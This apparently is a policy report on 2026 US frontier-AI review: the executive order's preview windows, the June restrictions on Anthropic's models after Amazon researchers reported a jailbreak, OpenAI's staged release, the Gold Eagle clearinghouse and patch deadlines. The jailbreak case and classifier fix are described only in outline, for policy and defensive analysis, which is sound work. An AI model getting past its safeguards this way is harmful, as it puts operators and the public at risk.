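Under the order, the government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". Public release comes later, on a date that the order doesn't regulate, so the 30-day limit applies to the period before partner release, not public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this sequence correctly and gives infrastructure companies as an example of trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the review as a preview for the government before public release, which is true but omits the release to partners.

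Operators may therefore get much less than 30 days. Suppose the government has a model for $g$ days before the partners do, and the partners have it for $p$ days before the public. If attackers get the capability on the day of public release, then:

$$\text{lead time} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if operators hear only when partners get the model} \\ g + p & \text{if the government warns them on its first day} \end{cases}$$

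The order limits the government review, $g$, to 30 days but sets no minimum for the partner preview, $p$. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for selected partners that summer lasted 13 days. The median operator in the invented example at the start needed 80 days to repair a flaw. With a 30-day review and a 13-day preview, that operator would be exposed for 67 days, or for 37 if it received a usable warning on the first day of the review. Section 3 doesn't require the government to give such a warning, and the confidentiality terms that protect developers could make one harder to give.

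The government's 30 days also reduce the time trusted partners have with a model before a competitor releases a similar one. If a rival releases a similar model on day 40, partners who got access to the first model on day 30 will have had it for only 10 days. An operator that isn't a trusted partner gets no access under section 3, although section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models "where appropriate".

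An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an article on the forum LessWrong. The article called the cut to 30 days probably a good change, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. It's unclear why the drafters first chose 90 days. That is also the customary embargo on disclosing a software flaw, but the match may be a coincidence.

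The window was probably cut because of concerns that the order could slow American companies competing with China. Trump withdrew a draft over those concerns in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to an article in Just Security. The longer window would have helped operators only if agencies had used it to warn them or start repairs. Otherwise, it could have delayed trusted partners' access to the model by another 60 days.

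### The June restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block most hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

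Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with that of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who publicly gave the government's side. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

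The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's researchers found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model they tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also wrote that the prompts supported defensive work.

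Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

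Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. So a month before the voluntary framework was due, the company had already agreed to much of what the framework was supposed to cover.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* suggested a larger government role,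 reporting that officials would approve customers case by case. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

| Model | Restriction | Selected partners allowed | Public release or return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Commerce letter, 12 June | 26 June | Not intended for the public |
| Fable 5 | Commerce letter, 12 June | No separate partner stage | 1 July |
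| GPT-5.6 | White House request, June | 26 June | 9 July |

Anthropic's restrictions were lifted at the end of June. OpenAI got its clearance in the second week of July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and released the model that Thursday, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), by Carnegie Endowment researchers Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, wrongly dates the lifting of OpenAI's restrictions to the end of June as well.

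### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which restricts what American companies may send abroad. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

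Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But it applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models enabled, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export either. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably count as releasing it. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights.

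The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to a technology was not a release. The government could reply that a competitor can copy some of Fable's abilities by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but the rule on foreigners in the United States still excludes finished programs.

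Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government had at least a plausible case. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might count. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the company disputed. Rozenshtein noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

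The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted its controls a week later, which left little time for a judge to rule before access returned.

### What defenders lost

Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 three days after its release, but some kept Mythos Preview, the version from April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* named Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos among them. Banks kept access too, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. The Commerce letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which probably explains why partners could keep the older model. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who kept it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned it would no longer get access.

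Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The demonstrations that worried officials are ones security teams often use to understand and repair a flaw. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reported fears that developers would now remove these abilities to avoid punishment, while Chinese developers and government hackers kept theirs. Moussouris thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier's extra false alarms partly support her view.

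By 26 June Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. About 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest, including foreign partners. The approved organisations had lost access for two weeks, which is a long time when a competitor may release a similar model within a month, though the older model limited the damage.

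Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the episode may make a developer hesitate to tell the government if it finds a dangerous ability in its next model. The 2024 proposals for capability reporting had depended on companies being willing to share such findings.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met AI companies the next day. The order had called for agencies to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to sources cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only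 participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

The order doesn't exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Section 3 refers to "AI models" without distinguishing how developers release them. Claims that the framework excludes open-weight models may come from confusion about who attended the August briefing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework, but that doesn't mean their models are exempt. The unpublished framework could still contain an exemption.

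A review works differently for open-weight models. Officials can approve a closed model partly because of its safeguards, and the developer can add better ones later, as Anthropic did in June. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore expect the bar for approving one to be very high. They want the government to develop tests for these models now, before a frightening result leads officials to ban them by default.

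Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble existing testing. CAISI, which already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. That removed one of the few ways outsiders could learn the test results.

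Very little is publicly known about how the government has used the framework since August. Neither the threshold nor a list of covered models is public, so outsiders can't tell whether a model released that autumn had crossed the threshold, or how long agencies had access to it. The clearest sign that the government and a company are jointly choosing who gets access is in Anthropic's own access programme, where the two have reviewed applications for the top level together since October. It's unclear whether they do so under the framework.

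### Should the government decide what is released?

The lightest form of review would rely on CAISI. According to a James Madison Institute article, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed that developers share with CAISI any model that has "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before its public release. The government could then look for threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, without a new law. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also favour starting with CAISI because it has most of the government's AI expertise and the best chance of keeping developers cooperative. But companies can still refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps in coverage.

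Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had suggested in the spring that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug". A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. A similar rule for AI would cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary review, and operators would know that no American developer could legally skip it. A supporter of binding review argued in Just Security that the order's benchmark was a sound basis for review, but that the administration had weakened it by leaving participation voluntary. Opponents fear that requiring approval would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. A threshold for general hacking skill is also harder to define than a test of whether a drug works for one disease.

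Supporters of minimal intervention worry more about who will control the approvals. The James Madison Institute predicted that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen dismiss most warnings about advanced AI as the hypotheticals of "doomers", though Sacks conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

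The June restrictions gave each side new evidence. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides which standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its own models, OpenAI accepted a limit on its release and then waited for clearance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI's response is good evidence that the request to limit its release carried a threat, even if nobody stated one, but two cases in one month are weaker evidence of a permanent system.

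Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst kind of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argued that the government had no standard process for judging a security problem, so it fell back on emergency export controls and private pressure. A proportionate response to the Amazon report might have been to require a better classifier by a deadline while keeping the models available to defenders.

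Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four measures: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone can find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would give officials a basis for deciding which jailbreaks to act on and which to leave to the developer.

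### Should the rules be public?

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark itself, and there are good reasons to classify the test questions and some of the results. Adversaries could learn from published tests which abilities American agencies consider most dangerous, and perhaps which systems they worry about. A developer could also use the tests to train a model to score just below the threshold.

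There is much less reason to hide the rest of the framework. An adversary would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, how a hospital system can apply to become a trusted partner, or how a developer can dispute a decision, but operators need to know these things to plan. A power company, for example, can't have staff ready for early access if it doesn't know it could qualify.

Smaller AI companies object on commercial grounds. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that critics feared officials were quietly deciding which companies got a head start. A large developer that has read the rules can prepare its next model for them, while a small one has to decide whether to join the process without being able to read them. Stan described a coalition of groups from the left and right that wanted the framework published.

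Others want details of the process published so that people can hold officials to account. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, criticised a process whose criteria, participants and reasoning were kept secret. Conner gave a hypothetical case in which officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart, and nobody finds out. He thinks an administration may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

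One compromise that seems workable is to classify the test questions but publish the procedure, the criteria for partners and a short notice whenever the government restricts a model. Officials could delay a notice that would reveal an unrepaired flaw, as researchers do during an embargo.

### When weeks of warning are not enough

The order's threshold measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone design a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model if it was no better at hacking than its predecessors. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect models to gain this kind of biological ability as developers train them for biological research, just as models gained hacking skill from training in software engineering.

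The paper describes Mythos as easy to deal with in some ways, because a few weeks might have been enough for software makers such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks to repair their own code. A software maker can write a patch in days and copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a few weeks is too optimistic for operators of old equipment.

Biological defences take a long time to deploy. A new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one dose at a time. Protective equipment requires factories and warehouses. Suppose a country needs a year to build up an adequate stock of masks. Even if the government used its 30 days to warn suppliers at once, and trusted partners then had the model for another 13 days, the country would still need another 322 days to finish the stockpile. Giving hospitals early access to the model would do little to speed up production.

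Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to begin preparing before any model triggers a warning. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies could monitor for unusual pathogens and stockpile equipment. Without these measures, officials who discovered that a model had a dangerous biological ability would have little choice but to hold it back for a long time. They could not hold back an open-weight model that was already public.

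## July to October 2026: a national clearinghouse and shorter repair deadlines

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 dealt with security flaws found by AI models. On 14 July 2026, six weeks after President Trump signed the order, his administration launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to speed up the early steps of a repair by receiving reports of flaws, checking and ranking them, and coordinating the work. To speed up the last step, CISA had issued a directive in June that gave federal agencies only three days to repair the most urgent flaws.

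### The Treasury takes the lead

Section 2(d) of the order is the legal basis for the clearinghouse, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That section told the Treasury secretary to set it up in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, as Inside Privacy explains. Participation is voluntary for AI developers and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle relied on the government's existing authorities and resources, so it can't order a company to repair anything and apparently came with no new money.

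The Treasury manages the clearinghouse with help from CISA. The launch announcement described the War Department's role only in general terms. Officials also said they would use commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Two weeks earlier, the government was still restricting some of those models.

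Choosing the Treasury made some sense, because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Moussouris, the disclosure expert who had criticised the June restrictions, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordination depends on trust, and that researchers and software makers had built that trust with CERT/CC and CISA over decades. Stamos wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, since Congress had given it this job. The Treasury works mostly with financial companies, so power companies and hospitals have the most to lose if CISA's part in the clearinghouse is weak.

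### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check a free software library that reads PDF invoices. The model finds that a malicious invoice can take over the computer that opens it. A hospital's billing program uses the same library. This example is invented, but its steps follow officials' descriptions of the process.

Gold Eagle should help before the bank starts. The order requires it to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping participants from wasting money on duplicate searches. If another participant has already searched the library, the bank can check something else.

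The bank sends its finding to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also operates CERT/CC. CISA was already using VINCE for coordinated disclosure, although some launch coverage called it new. In August CISA released software, also called Gold Eagle, to process AI-found flaws in bulk. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) lists its tasks as taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. If two participants reported the same mistake in the library, the software should combine their reports. Validation would then show whether the flaw was real, for example by opening a malicious invoice on an isolated computer.

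A report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, and CERT/CC can contact the library's maintainers. A team of government and industry engineers is supposed to rank the flaws and help fix them, an official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The engineers might rank this flaw highly because anyone can email an invoice to a hospital.

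Once the maintainers have a patch, the clearinghouse has to tell everyone who needs it. At launch, officials were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaking it. The company that makes the billing program then has to add the repaired library, and the hospital has to test and install the new version. Gold Eagle can tell them which fixes to prioritize, but it can't add or install the fixes for them.

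Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important role for the government. He considered validating reports less pressing, because organisations had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. That may be true of well-staffed companies, but more than half of the reports Stenberg had assessed at curl were not vulnerabilities, so checking reports before they reach volunteers would still save a lot of work.

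Ranking flaws is harder to do centrally. The government often knows which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, and can tell a software maker which flaws to fix first. But Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no single order of repair suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. In Moussouris's example, a hospital that opens invoices on the network that carries patients' records should hurry, while another user might open them on an isolated machine and have less reason to rush.

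### Capacity, leaks and lawsuits

The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports, but it gave no figures for reports received or flaws repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Moussouris advised the government to measure repair rates and times at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

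She also said CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Software can merge duplicate reports quickly, but somebody still has to persuade a maintainer to act on them, and CISA was short of staff. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published advice on running a disclosure programme. Moussouris complained that it left out the international standard she had helped write on investigating and repairing reported flaws.

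Gold Eagle will also cover only some of the flaws being found, because most people who find one will still tell the software's maker first, and researchers outside the scheme can scan whatever they like. Moussouris thought a realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

Several private schemes had started at about the same time. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells repairs. Stamos saw no need for the government to step in. CISA answered that the clearinghouse supplements private work rather than replacing it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thought it could help local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws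 themselves. These operators are the best reason for a public scheme, because a company selling repairs will look for customers who can pay.

A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target, because someone who broke into it could get details of flaws in many products without attacking each maker. Officials said they were designing the distribution system to prevent leaks, but they published no details that outsiders could check. Moussouris pointed out that CISA had left keys to an Amazon cloud account in a public code repository for six months. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported that members of Congress questioned bank regulators on 1 December after intruders breached a Treasury system. Nothing published links that breach to Gold Eagle, but the breach makes the concern harder to dismiss. A clearinghouse could reduce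 the damage from a break-in by keeping exploits separate from reports and deleting details once most users had installed the patch.

Companies have their own reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said there was little information about how the government would protect companies that reported them voluntarily. A company may be especially reluctant when no patch exists, because its report would prove it knew about a danger it hadn't removed. *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, by the law firm Steptoe, listed legal privilege and public disclosure among the questions companies had to settle.

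Officials relied on the information-sharing law of 2015 to answer this. One told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The law's protection now expires on 11 December 2026. The House included an extension in its annual defence bill, but the bill was still waiting for the Senate, according to Global Finance. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, suggested that companies could also seek protection in their participation contracts. It advised them to ask a lawyer if they weren't sure the law covered everything they would do through Gold Eagle.

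CISA's older programme for sharing signs of attacks is a discouraging precedent. It had 252 participants from outside the federal government in 2020 and now has 87. Participation was already down in 2023 and 2024, before the law first lapsed, so renewing the law may not be enough to bring companies back.

### Three days, fourteen or sixty

CISA issued its directive on priorities, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June. It replaced two earlier directives, one on systems exposed to the internet and one on known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that CISA has listed because attackers are using them. The earlier directives set fixed deadlines, whereas *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on the answers to four questions.

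| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Can the public internet reach the machine? | An attacker doesn't have to get inside the network first |
| Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? | Somebody is already using it |
| Can an attacker automate every step? | One person can attack thousands of machines |
| Does the attacker get total or only partial control? | Total control does more damage |

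CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every officially numbered flaw, so an agency only has to answer the question about exposure. This saves time, but the published answers can't account for how much a particular hospital or department depends on the machine. That part of Moussouris's criticism applies to both the directive and Gold Eagle.

If a flaw falls in the most dangerous category on all four questions, the agency has three days to fix it. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days and, for the lowest risks, the next scheduled upgrade. The agency must also check whether intruders got in before the repair. This check addresses a problem seen in the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange attacks, where intruders could remain in a network after a patch had closed their way in.

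Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. CISA tested them on data from one large agency and found that only 1 percent of its flaws needed repair within three days, while 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Butera said the delay on minor flaws would free staff for urgent ones, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. One agency's past data can't show how frequent they will be, because the share of urgent flaws will rise if AI helps attackers exploit more flaws.

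Shorter deadlines don't guarantee faster repairs. SecurityWeek noted that the directive on known exploited flaws had not penalised agencies that missed its deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* says the three-day limit assumes that a patch or some other protection already exists.

The directive is only advice for private operators, though CISA "strongly encouraged" them to adopt it, AFCEA reported. Some regulators gave similar advice. New York's Department of Financial Services recommended that banks and insurers consider whether they needed to find and fix flaws faster.

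### How long repairs take in practice

Recent data give a rough idea of whether defenders have enough lead time for discovery, validation, patching and installation.

| Step | Figure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers start using a flaw | On average, 7 days before the patch | Covers only flaws that attackers used |
| Maintainers patch flaws reported by Anthropic | 629 of 5,087 by 2 November 2026 | Some makers fix flaws without saying so |
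| Organisations install patches for known exploited flaws | Median of 43 days, with 26 percent fully repaired in 2025 | Doesn't describe less urgent flaws |

The security company Mandiant published the attack figure in March 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The figure applies only to flaws that attackers use, and they never use most flaws. For the ones they do use, defenders often have no lead time to patch.

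The installation figures come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited when explaining the directive. The share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully repaired fell from 38 percent to 26 percent in a year. If the median of 43 days counts only finished repairs, it understates how long repairs usually take, because it leaves out the roughly three quarters of flaws that were not fully repaired.

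If attackers start using a flaw 7 days before the patch comes out, and a system's owner takes 43 days to install the patch, the system is open to attack for 50 days. An agency that meets the three-day deadline could reduce this to 10 days if the clock starts when the patch comes out. These figures are rough because they combine an average from one set of flaws with a median from another. Still, faster installation can remove most of the exposure, though not the days before a patch exists.

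The backlog of AI-found flaws grew over the summer. In July, Moussouris counted 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported. By 2 November, the patched share had doubled from about 6 to 12 percent, but the number of flaws without a recorded patch had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over that period, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for each new patch. Moussouris complained that Anthropic wasn't keeping its dashboard current, so some of the patches recorded later may date from before July.

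In November, Anthropic had about 28,000 more candidate flaws that had been neither reviewed nor sent to maintainers. Many may be duplicates or mistakes. Even so, a clearinghouse that speeds up intake and validation will mostly shift this backlog to the maintainers unless they also get help with repairs.

Operators also had more patches to deal with. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) lists 622 flaws in Microsoft's monthly release for July, plus 427 in the software behind its Edge browser. *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) lists 570 Microsoft fixes that month, up from 55 in Bicer's *Patch Tuesday February 2026*. February was unusually quiet, so this tenfold increase overstates the trend. In November, Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and code, fixed 318 flaws in one batch, and Google fixed 204 in Chrome, according to CESNET's *Overview of interesting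 vulnerabilities*.

Installation work doesn't increase in proportion to the number of flaws, because a single update can fix hundreds. But operators have more to test in an update with hundreds of changes, and if something breaks, the cause is harder to find.

### When the patch causes the outage

A patch can break other programs that rely on the behaviour it changes, and installing it may mean restarting a machine while people need it. Makers can also get a patch wrong, as Apache did with its first Log4j repair. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, released to customers around the world almost at once, crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

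Operators usually reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and checking that everything still works. They also keep a copy of the old version in case they need to go back. This takes time, during which the other machines stay exposed. A simple rule shows when the wait is worthwhile. Suppose testing takes $d$ days, the chance of an attack is $h$ a day, and an attack would cost $A$ days of service. Testing reduces the chance that the patch breaks the system from $q$ to $q'$, and a broken system would cost $B$ days of service. Testing first is better if

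$$h \times d \times A \;<\; (q - q') \times B$$

In a hypothetical case, a hospital would lose 20 days of service to an attack and one day to a bad patch. Testing the patch for five days cuts the chance that it is bad from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, which saves 0.015 days of service on average. If the system is on an internal network with a 0.01 percent chance of attack each day, the hospital would lose an average of 0.01 days by waiting, so it should test first. If the system is exposed to the internet and attackers are already using the flaw, the daily chance might be 1 percent. The hospital would then lose a full day of service on average by waiting, so it should patch at once.

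CISA's four questions fit this rule quite well. Exposure, known attacks and automation raise the chance of an attack, and total control by the attacker increases the damage. None of the questions covers the damage from a failed patch, which may be severe for a payment system or a power plant. CISA told agencies to contact it if they would have severe difficulty installing a particular patch. A private operator that adopts the deadlines as good practice should plan for similar exceptions.

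AI can write a repair in minutes, which could make hasty patches more common. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says some experts have warned that AI-generated code introduces new flaws more than 10 percent of the time. That figure covers code in general, so it may not apply to small repairs that an experienced maintainer has checked.

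### When there is no patch

In April 2026 the researcher Jakob Wolffhechel published 89 flaws he had found in Citrix XenServer, software that lets one machine run many virtual computers. No patches were available. SANS, a security training organisation, advised operators to limit access to the interface that other programs use to control XenServer.

An operator can isolate a vulnerable interface by setting its firewall so that only a few administrators' machines can reach it. The flaws are still there, but an attacker first has to get into one of those machines. Isolation is often the quickest protection, as long as the operator knows which other systems need the connection. Blocking one of those systems can cause an outage.

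Another option is to disable the faulty part. In the invoice example, the hospital could switch off automatic opening of PDF files and have staff type in the details. That would be slow, but the billing program could keep working. Disabling a part is harder if the service can't run without it.

Operators need to monitor their systems in either case, because attackers may already have broken in. Wolffhechel advised XenServer users to assume this had happened, because the flaws had existed since the product's beginning. An operator would look for unfamiliar accounts, unusual connections and virtual machines that nobody remembers creating. In November CESNET listed fixes for several XenServer flaws, but it is unclear whether any of the 89 were among those fixed. An operator may therefore depend on temporary measures for months, and some industrial equipment will never get a patch.

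### Help for the people who write the patches

Volunteers maintain many of the programs in which AI is finding flaws, and each new vulnerability report mostly gives them more work. OSS Scanner, the free tool Anthropic launched for them in October, should suit projects that have never had a proper security review, but it is less useful for those that already have more valid reports than they can handle.

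Those projects need people who can write, test and review patches. Gold Eagle's engineers could do some of this work. Officials also promised the open-source community their full support, but announced no funding for it. The clearinghouse could also share the patches that companies sometimes write for old versions of programs, which the maintainers no longer support. A hospital that still runs one of those versions could use such a patch to avoid a long and risky upgrade.

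Moussouris wanted governments to pay maintainers and to require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. She also suggested making commercial vendors legally liable for flaws in their products. Liability would give vendors a reason to fix the components they depend on, but it could make them less willing to tell a clearinghouse about unrepaired flaws. The Year 2000 disclosure law avoided this conflict by protecting only what companies said about their products.

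The CSIS strategy would give the government a larger role. It called for organisations to strengthen their defences within a few months, while access to the best models was still limited. Congress would require security checks across government and private networks, or at least create strong incentives for them, and would fund work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. Technology companies would share tools and expertise with these groups. General patches would be free, and engineers would write special ones for old industrial systems.

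CSIS also wanted the government to use its buying power. Agencies would work with AI and software companies on minimum security requirements, which would apply to federal purchases and contractors six months after the government set them. This is one of the plan's more practical ideas, because a vendor that improves a product for the government will usually sell the improved version to hospitals and banks too. But the requirements would mainly affect new purchases, and many operators keep their software for years.

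For the longer term, CSIS proposed a new federally funded research centre. CISA would design a system for tracking breaches, and the centre would run it, help coordinate patches and publish trends every quarter. These figures could show whether Gold Eagle and the new deadlines were reducing successful attacks. But the centre would need money and staff, and could not be ready within the few months that CSIS gave operators to prepare.

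The plan relies on AI to make up some of the time by monitoring networks continuously and repairing flaws as it finds them. CSIS acknowledged that the strongest results so far came from controlled tests and pilot projects. It also expected small firms and utilities to fall behind without outside help, because they often lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency.

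## April to December 2026: power companies and hospitals

In the weeks after the April warning, large banks repaired some flaws within days. A power company may have to wait months before it can safely switch off equipment to patch it, and a hospital may have to wait for a device's maker to write the patch. Thirty days of warning therefore helps them less than it helps banks, and most of what they can do in that time doesn't involve patching.

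### Why patches wait at a power company

Power companies keep their operational technology for decades. Constantin reported that operators often cannot shut it down to update it, so some known flaws go unrepaired for years.

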